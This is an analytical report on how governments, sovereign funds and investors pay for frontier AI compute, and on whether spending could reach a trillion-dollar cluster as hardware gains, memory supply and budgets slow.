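| EU fund for AI gigafactories, 2025 | €20 billion ($23 billion) | Planned fund | Data centres for training large models |
| UAE investment in the United States, 2025 | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Pledge | AI, chips, energy and manufacturing |

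China's government probably funds a larger share of national AI investment than any other government does. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese AI capex would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, with about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) from the government. The government's part would be most of the total, but less than a seventh of what the four American companies spent.

State investors have also put money directly into laboratories. In March 2025 Z.ai raised about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) in rounds that included investment funds from the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. That is slightly more than the $216 million Z.ai spent on R&D compute over roughly the year to mid-2025, so city governments and their co-investors can pay for a laboratory that stays close behind the frontier.

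American export controls limit what Chinese money can buy. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. China's chip fund tries to solve this by paying for domestic factories, but new factories take years to produce competitive chips.

Some Chinese provinces have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use domestic chips. According to the Financial Times, these chips need 30–50% more power than Nvidia's H20 to do the same work. Halving the bill would more than offset the cost of that extra power, but it would not make the chips less expensive, and they usually account for much more of a training run's cost than electricity.

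Gulf sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, have bought stakes in several American laboratories. MGX of Abu Dhabi has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. In February 2026, Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's fund, announced a $3 billion investment in xAI. Laboratories can spend this money on training as freely as money from any other investor, but $3 billion would cover only about three weeks of OpenAI's compute bill.

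The Gulf's sovereign funds could invest far more. Together they hold roughly $5 trillion, so moving 5% of it into AI would provide $250 billion. But they could do that only once, and they would have to sell other investments or stop buying them. Amodei told Anthropic's staff in 2025 that the Middle East easily had $100 billion or more of capital available. He said he disliked the prospect of enriching authoritarian governments but thought it hard to run a business without doing so.

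Gulf states also pay for data centres on their own territory. In Abu Dhabi, the local company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt site for OpenAI and its partners, within a 5-gigawatt campus. Such projects give the host country computing capacity, jobs and better access to American chips. They support training only if a laboratory chooses to train models there, and American officials may not want laboratories to train or store their best models abroad.

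Europe's plans are small compared with private American spending. In February 2025 the European Commission said it would mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for four or five gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By the following month, xAI had a cluster of 200,000 chips. The gigafactory fund is slightly less than what OpenAI will probably spend on R&D compute in 2026. The Commission expected private companies to pay for most of the construction.

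The EU initially invited expressions of interest and received 76, which shows that many companies would like a subsidised data centre but is weaker evidence that they have customers or money for one. Apricitas, an economics newsletter, finds no acceleration in European or Japanese computer investment comparable to the American boom. Public money in Europe would therefore have to replace much of the private investment that American governments can rely on.

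### Why most countries cannot afford the frontier

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that only a handful of states could train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They cite the rapid growth in training costs and the dominance of the United States and China, which control about 90% of the computing power that developers use for frontier systems.

Britain is a useful test case because it is a rich country with many AI researchers. Its GDP is about $4 trillion, so spending 0.4% of GDP on AI would come to $16 billion a year, about two-thirds of OpenAI's probable R&D compute spending in 2026. If OpenAI's spending tripled in each of the following two years while the British budget stayed the same, that share would fall to 7%. If OpenAI's spending grew only 1.6-fold a year, it would still fall to 25%.

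A country content to follow rather than lead would need much less. Z.ai's and MiniMax's R&D compute budgets in 2025 were each less than 0.01% of British GDP. So the argument rules out most attempts to lead, but it doesn't show that a medium-sized country couldn't train a good model of its own. The costs of following have probably risen since 2025, and a national laboratory might not be as efficient as those two companies.

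Whether a follower's model is good enough depends on its purpose. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British and American tests in which Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model from July 2026, completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one attempt out of ten. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. That gap may not matter for office work, but a government that has to defend its hospitals and power grid might consider it serious.

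Countries also have reason to worry about relying on foreign models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models for everyone, including governments allied with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries run models on their own computers, keep open-weight models as a reserve, negotiate guaranteed access and share computing capacity with their neighbours. Most of the spending on these measures would go to inference and not increase training budgets.

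### Whether governments would keep paying after investors stopped

Security is the strongest reason to think governments might keep funding frontier AI after investors stop. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that AI far beyond human ability could give whoever controls it an unmatched strategic advantage, and that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will start to see AI this way around 2026 or 2027 and launch a Manhattan Project for AI.

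The original Manhattan Project shows how far over budget a frightened government will let a project run. Officials first expected it to cost about $148 million, but it cost 15 times that. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a blank cheque in February 1944 without knowing what the money was for. An AI company that overspent by that factor would lose its investors' support unless it had large revenues or a very convincing plan.

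Judging by Apollo, such support may not last. The programme's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and then fell quickly. The government stopped paying once the programme had achieved its goal. AI training has no equivalent end point, and each new model costs more than the last, so governments would have to keep increasing their budgets without knowing when they could stop.

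The American energy research programme that followed the 1973 oil crisis may be a better comparison. Like AI, and unlike the bomb or the Moon rocket, energy technology needed private customers. The programme's budget peaked at only 0.1% of GDP and fell during the 1980s as oil became cheaper. In 1986 the government closed its Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which had supported projects that industry considered too risky. If public support for AI depends on its commercial promise, a slump could reduce both public funding and private investment at once.

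*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes Aschenbrenner's prediction and cites electricity, aerospace and the internet, important technologies that governments did not take over in the way he predicts for AI. A commenter replies that those industries lacked a single difficult step that a state could control. For the bomb, that step was producing uranium and plutonium, and for AI it may be building huge computing clusters. That makes government control of AI more practical, but control costs a government less than ownership, because a government that only wants to secure the clusters or decide who may use them can regulate their owners and leave investors to pay.

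The US government could borrow enough for a project on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo. The federal deficit was about $1.8 trillion in the 2025 financial year, so another $128 billion would have raised it by 7%. A project that tripled in cost every year would be harder to fund this way, and even $128 billion would have to compete with pensions, health care and defence. Belfield notes that governments borrowed heavily for the world wars and the pandemic but refused to borrow trillions for clean energy. He expects them to treat AI more like clean energy, unless they come to see it as an emergency.

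Public money also brings political risk for labs. In early 2026 the Trump administration tried to cut Anthropic off from federal work because of a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. A developer that depended on the government for half its compute would have found it much harder to refuse the government's terms.

Speed and chip supply are the most immediate limits on a state-led project. Public procurement is slower than private purchasing, and strict security rules would exclude many foreign researchers and slow down the rest. While chips remain scarce, a government spending another $128 billion will mostly raise prices or take chips from companies already using them for AI. Its money would add much more computing power if private investors had withdrawn and factories had chips to spare.

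## A trillion-dollar computing cluster: whether spending could reach it as hardware gains slow

In 2024 Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicted a $1 trillion computing cluster by about 2030, and Belfield expected one some time after that. Early the same year, Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, but investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief, according to Epoch AI. Nobody has ordered a trillion-dollar cluster yet. But a 10-gigawatt campus like the one OpenAI leased in August 2026 reportedly costs more than $500 billion including chips, so two of them would cost more than $1 trillion.

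A "trillion-dollar cluster" can mean one machine that trains one model, or all the computing that one developer uses. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because developers can spread a training run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra.

### What $1 trillion would buy

Deutsche Bank published the most recent calculation in October 2026. It assumed training artificial general intelligence would take 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times as much as Grok 4's training used. To finish in four months, a developer would need about 7.8 million of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, 26 gigawatts of power and roughly $900 billion of hardware, according to 新浪网's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026), a news summary of the bank's report.

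These figures come to $115,000 and 3.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the supporting infrastructure. Each chip would have to perform about 12,000 trillion operations a second throughout the run. That is about a third of the peak speed Nvidia advertises for training in 4-bit arithmetic, so the estimate assumes very low precision. Nobody knows whether 10^30 FLOP is the right amount, but training compute would reach it in spring 2030 if it continued its current trend of growing 5-fold a year, starting from Grok 4's level in July 2025.

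The $900 billion is the price of the machines, not of one run. If the hardware lasted five years, a four-month run would use up a fifteenth of its value, or $60 billion, plus about $6 billion of electricity. Deutsche Bank expects the same computing power to cost about $200 billion by 2030 and a single run about $20 billion. That forecast requires price-performance to improve by a factor of 1.46 a year, close to the recent rate for chips. The table shows the costs if it improves more slowly and a run still costs a tenth of the hardware's price.

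| Yearly gain in price-performance, 2026 to 2030 | Hardware for a 10^30 FLOP run | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.46 times (Deutsche Bank's forecast) | $200 billion | $20 billion |
| 1.2 times | $430 billion | $43 billion |
| None | $900 billion | $90 billion |

With normal hardware progress, a developer could stay on the compute trend until 2030 without a trillion-dollar cluster. If hardware stopped improving, the developer would need a cluster costing about $900 billion by around 2030.

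At Deutsche Bank's prices, $1 trillion would buy 8.7 million chips drawing 29 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts, and at that rate $1 trillion would buy about 31 gigawatts. About 30 gigawatts is 6% of average US electricity use. If the developer paid for everything in one year, the cost would be about 0.8% of the world's yearly output, or 3% of US GDP.

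The cluster would cost $200 billion a year if written off over five years, plus $21 billion a year for electricity. OpenAI's forecasts imply that it will spend roughly $300 billion on compute in 2030. If $2 billion a year still rents $5 billion of equipment, as in the hypothetical cluster at the start, OpenAI could rent about $750 billion of equipment. That is close to a trillion dollars' worth, though OpenAI would use much of it to serve customers.

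Deutsche Bank's view of the boom has varied. In September 2025 it warned that AI investment was unsustainable because technology spending could not stay "parabolic", as Fortune (2025) reported. The four largest spenders have since planned to increase spending by about 75–80% in 2026. The October report is more positive about returns, and 新浪网 stresses that the bank's case for them doesn't depend on superintelligence. The bank expects AI revenue outside China to pass $200 billion in 2026, up from less than $1 billion in 2022.

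### Why larger projects could slow investment down

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that spending would slow well before it reached $1 trillion, for two reasons. Investors don't know what a much larger cluster will earn, so they prefer to expand in stages and see the results of each before paying for the next. Each stage also takes longer than the last, because larger projects require slower kinds of work.

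| Developer's investment in compute | Slowest step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 years |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 0.5 years |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Adding equipment to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

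Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead time, the time from planning a new model to releasing it. Its projection starts from OpenAI's stock of compute, which it valued at more than $15 billion and expected to grow 2.2-fold a year. At that rate OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to around 2035.

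A five-year delay looks too long at first, since going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases. The explanation is that the delays add up. Growth of 2.2-fold is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each step adds about a third of a year to the lead time. If investors wait for the results of each step before paying for the next, every step takes a third of a year longer than the one before:

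| Stock of compute | Date without longer lead times | Length of the step with them | Date with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | mid-2025 | – | mid-2025 |
| $33 billion | mid-2026 | 1.0 years | mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | mid-2027 | 1.3 years | late 2027 |
| $160 billion | mid-2028 | 1.7 years | mid-2029 |
| $350 billion | mid-2029 | 2.0 years | mid-2031 |
| $770 billion | mid-2030 | 2.4 years | late 2033 |
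| $1 trillion | late 2030 | 0.9 years (part of a step) | late 2034 |

This simple calculation comes within a few months of Epoch AI's date, but the result is sensitive to the size of the delay, and Epoch AI is not quite consistent about that. It mentions eight months per tenfold increase in one place, which would give mid-2033, but it also considers four months plausible, which would give early 2032.

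Waiting for results from each stage before ordering the next delays the cluster more than the lead times themselves do. If investors didn't wait, orders would keep growing at the old rate but take longer to arrive. The lead time would rise by 1.8 years on the way to $1 trillion, so the cluster would arrive in 2032.

Investors have not waited much so far. Anthropic has signed commitments worth about $900 billion, some for capacity that starts in 2031, and OpenAI has leased a campus that opens in stages from 2028. Neither company knows what its models will earn by then. But many of these deals leave room to cancel or withhold money, as Epoch AI's argument would suggest. Anthropic could still cancel almost a quarter of its commitments or see them lapse, Amazon made $35 billion of its investment in OpenAI conditional, and Anthropic's chip lenders release their money in about 16 stages.

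Epoch AI's starting figures also look too low now. It based its growth rate on OpenAI's yearly spending on compute, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. OpenAI then committed to about $50 billion for 2026, nearly three times what it spent in 2025. At the rental rate used above, $50 billion a year pays for about $125 billion of equipment, nearly four times the $33 billion in the table. If its spending then grew 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI now plans, it would reach $1 trillion of equipment in late 2030, so the higher starting point roughly makes up for the slower growth.

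Records for single sites show no slowdown yet. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months. Costs have grown more slowly, doubling every 13 months by Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. At that rate, the cost of a record site would rise from $35 billion to $1 trillion in about five years. But developers planned today's record sites one to three years ago, so these records can't show whether investors are becoming more hesitant about the next ones.

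### If budgets stop growing around 2028

Budgets could also level off because the next cluster costs more than anyone will pay. Compute could then grow only as fast as hardware price-performance improves.

| Year | Training system | Speed in 16-bit arithmetic (FLOP per second) | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7 × 10^18 | $0.8 billion |
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100 chips | 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
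| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene | 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | On trend | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | On trend | – | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, the speed of these systems grew about 3.55-fold a year. Since 2024, their cost has grown about 2.35-fold a year, and cheaper computing accounts for most of the remaining growth in speed. A $140 billion system in 2028 is just about plausible, but a $770 billion system in 2030 is hard to imagine unless AI has become far more valuable by then.

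If budgets levelled off after 2028, training systems would get faster only through better price-performance, by about 1.4 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, that growth is 3.8 times slower than before. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times faster in the six years from 2022, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050. If price-performance improved by only 1.2 times a year, that second increase would take 42 years.

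This argument depends on a guess about the market. If AI stays about as useful as it was in 2025, a winning company might earn on the order of $100 billion a year, about what one of today's technology giants earns from a product that nearly everyone finds mildly useful. That could pay for a $200 billion building project every two years. If AI can do a good part of people's paid work, the relevant market is the world's wages, and the limit on spending is far higher.

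A limit of $140 billion now looks too low. OpenAI's new campus alone would cost several times as much, and OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $105 billion in August 2026, which was still growing quickly. But a higher limit would only delay the slowdown. If costs kept growing 2.35-fold a year until a system cost $1 trillion, the slowdown would come 2.3 years later.

There are several objections to the 22-year figure:

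- **Chip sellers' profits could shrink.** When demand stops growing, sellers have to compete harder. If they gave up nearly all their margin on a training system, it might cost up to 60% less, which is worth about 2.8 years of normal progress. They could give it up only once, and Google already avoids much of it by designing its own chips.
- **Factories would keep expanding.** Suppose the area of silicon that factories produce grows 1.3-fold a year and the computing power of each square millimetre 1.2-fold. The compute available would grow 1.56-fold a year, which makes the slowdown about 2.8-fold instead of 3.8-fold.
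- **Budgets would probably still grow slowly.** Growth of 10% a year, as more people adopt AI, would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward from 2050 to about 2045.

Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so if AI companies stopped increasing their chip purchases each year, price-performance might improve even more slowly. Sales of chips for phones and other devices could keep some of that research going, but sales of AI chips now fund a large part of it.

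Growth also might not slow smoothly. Companies that had built for a boom could go bankrupt around 2030, and investment would then resume from a lower level. The 22-year figure doesn't account for such a crash.

### Memory prices and the cost of a run in 2030

Memory prices already threaten hardware gains. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that contract prices for standard memory rose around 90% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and that memory now makes up 40–50% of the cost of an AI chip's components. Matsuoka, who works at Japan's RIKEN research institute, expects significant new factory capacity only in 2027 and 2028. The head of SK Hynix has warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

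Matsuoka starts from a frontier training run that costs $1.5 billion in 2026 and assumes that training compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The cost of each operation falls by 25% a year if memory prices return to normal from 2028, and by only 10% if the shortage lasts. So:

cost in 2030 = $1.5 billion × 2.5^4 × (1 − yearly fall in the cost of an operation)^4

This gives $18 billion in the normal case and $38 billion in the shortage. The shortage roughly doubles the cost of a run, but Matsuoka's assumption about compute growth matters much more. The assumed growth rate of 2.5-fold is half the recent 5-fold trend, and keeping to that trend would multiply the 2030 cost by 16.

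| Growth in training compute | Cost of an operation falls 25% a year | Falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year (Matsuoka) | $18 billion | $38 billion |
| 5-fold a year (recent trend) | about $300 billion | about $615 billion |

Nobody is likely to spend $300 billion on one training run in 2030. The scenarios are more useful for showing a slowdown that has already begun, in which one run in 2030 costs about as much as OpenAI probably spends on all its R&D compute this year.

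Matsuoka doubts that customers will pay for even this much. While frontier runs become more expensive, he expects the cost of reproducing the previous frontier from open-weight models to fall towards $5 million. A frontier run would then cost 3,600 to 7,400 times as much as a reproduction, compared with about 40 times today. Only customers who need the best model would pay enough to recover the difference, and he thinks they will be a minority.

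He also estimates how much demand the planned data centres need. In his main case, software improvements let a chip serve about 30% more text each year with the same memory traffic. Customers' use of AI would therefore have to roughly double each year for four years to keep the new capacity busy and profitable. If those improvements slowed to 15% a year, demand would need to grow only 1.6-fold. Slower technical progress would make each model more expensive to train, but it would protect companies that have already bought chips.

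Equipment due for delivery in 2028 and 2029 is the most exposed, because buyers are signing contracts for it now. Matsuoka gives a 25% chance to a crash in which AI becomes a cheap commodity. That number is a judgement, and he admits that there are too few data since spring 2026 to show whether demand growth has changed.

### What money can speed up and what it can't

Money helps most with chip factories and power equipment, though the results take years. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made one to two million H100 chips in 2024. Deutsche Bank's cluster would need 7.8 million much larger chips. Chipmakers can expand an existing factory in about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for machines from ASML. They will do this, or build a new factory, if buyers commit early enough to cover the risk. Otherwise they are cautious, because a slump would leave them with an empty factory.

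The supply of AI chips is already growing more slowly than it did after ChatGPT's release. New computing capacity grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown in the data, but it isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the sales figures.

Money can also ease shortages of electrical equipment. 新浪网 reports that some transformers take up to three years to arrive. A rich buyer can pay to be served sooner, which makes others wait longer, or give the manufacturer a reason to expand. If gas turbines are available, the buyer can also install them beside the data centre instead of waiting for the grid.

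Construction time varies less predictably. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days by using an existing factory building and generating some of its own power. A data centre of that size usually takes one to two years. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, which is planned to be several times larger, may take four to five years. Developers can put up several buildings at once, but they may want to learn from the first before starting the others.

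Permits and grid connections depend on other people's decisions. US federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle under the current government. Large power plants have taken two to six years to build. Applying for permits before raising the money costs a developer little and may save a year or more. The developer can also divide a 30-gigawatt cluster among ten or more sites so that no single grid has to supply all the power.

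Local opposition can block a site almost regardless of how much a developer is willing to spend. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue after residents objected to its demand for water and electricity. The developer then tried to build outside the city. Such opposition delays projects and moves them elsewhere, but a company that needs dozens of sites can't avoid it everywhere. Building quickly can also provoke opposition. At Colossus, xAI ran gas turbines before it had permits for them, and neighbours complained about the pollution.

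Developers cannot buy more human writing either. High-quality public text may run out between 2026 and 2032, according to an estimate reported by 新浪网. The largest datasets that developers have disclosed contain around 40 trillion tokens, while some scaling measurements suggest that the 2028 system in the earlier table could use 1,400 trillion. Developers can repeat the same text about five times with little loss. Models can also generate more text, but someone has to check that it is correct. This is easier in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often do the checking.

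Laws can limit training even where the money, chips and power are available. American export controls already limit it in China. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. A government could also limit what its own companies do with their chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies use no more than 15% of their compute for research to make models more capable, and that independent auditors check how they divide it. The companies could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

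Larsen and Dean estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of extremely fast progress in which AI improves itself) by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar delay for research compute. If a company now spends half its compute on research, capping that share at 15% cuts its research compute by 70%. The company then needs 3.3 times as much total compute to restore its research compute, which takes 13 months if its total triples every year. A percentage cap therefore only postpones the growth of research budgets. It could even help pay for a trillion-dollar cluster, because more of the chips would earn money. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay is probably not enough and want governments to use it to agree on stricter rules.

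### What slower growth would do to AI progress

Epoch AI thinks developers could keep enlarging training runs 5-fold a year for another one or two years, even if their total compute grows more slowly, by giving the runs a larger share of it. If a developer's total R&D compute grew 3.1-fold a year, based on Epoch AI's figure of 2.2-fold growth in spending and a 1.4-fold gain in price-performance, final training runs that started at a tenth of that compute would take 16% after one year and 26% after two. Experiments would get the remainder, which would still grow, but more slowly than before.

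After that, training runs have to grow more slowly too. Better algorithms partly offset the slowdown by getting more out of each operation, which raises effective compute. The table assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year regardless of budgets.

| Budgets and hardware | Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute | Pace compared with the recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets grow 3.5-fold a year, price-performance 1.4-fold | 5-fold | 15-fold | 100% |
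| Budgets grow 1.6-fold, price-performance 1.4-fold | 2.2-fold | 6.7-fold | 70% |
| Budgets stop growing, price-performance 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 4.2-fold | 53% |
| Budgets and price-performance both stop | None | 3-fold | 41% |

The last column compares growth on a logarithmic scale, in line with the scaling laws. Even without more spending or better chips, progress would continue at about two-fifths of its recent pace.

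That is probably too optimistic, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. With less compute, they would run fewer experiments, or smaller ones that may not show what works in a large model. Some of the most important past improvements also gave larger gains in larger runs. If budgets stopped growing, price-performance stopped improving, and algorithmic progress fell to 2-fold a year, the overall pace would be a quarter of the recent one.

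If training budgets were frozen, algorithms would have to improve almost 11-fold a year instead of 3-fold to compensate fully, a little more than twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. In Greenblatt's model of research, this would take about four times as much effective labour if experiment compute stayed fixed. AI researchers might provide that labour, but Anthropic's recent acceleration doesn't show that they could, because its compute was also growing quickly. They would also have to speed up further as the easiest discoveries ran out.

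Customers would notice a slowdown in training less than researchers would. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years, according to Deutsche Bank figures reported by 新浪网. Existing models can become much cheaper to run without another record-breaking training run. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

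Customers' use of AI seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them, according to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* While this lasts, a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute gives up more and more revenue for each chip it keeps for research. It could earn more in the short run by training less, but its rivals would then catch up sooner, and it would have to lower its prices just when it needed money for the next model.
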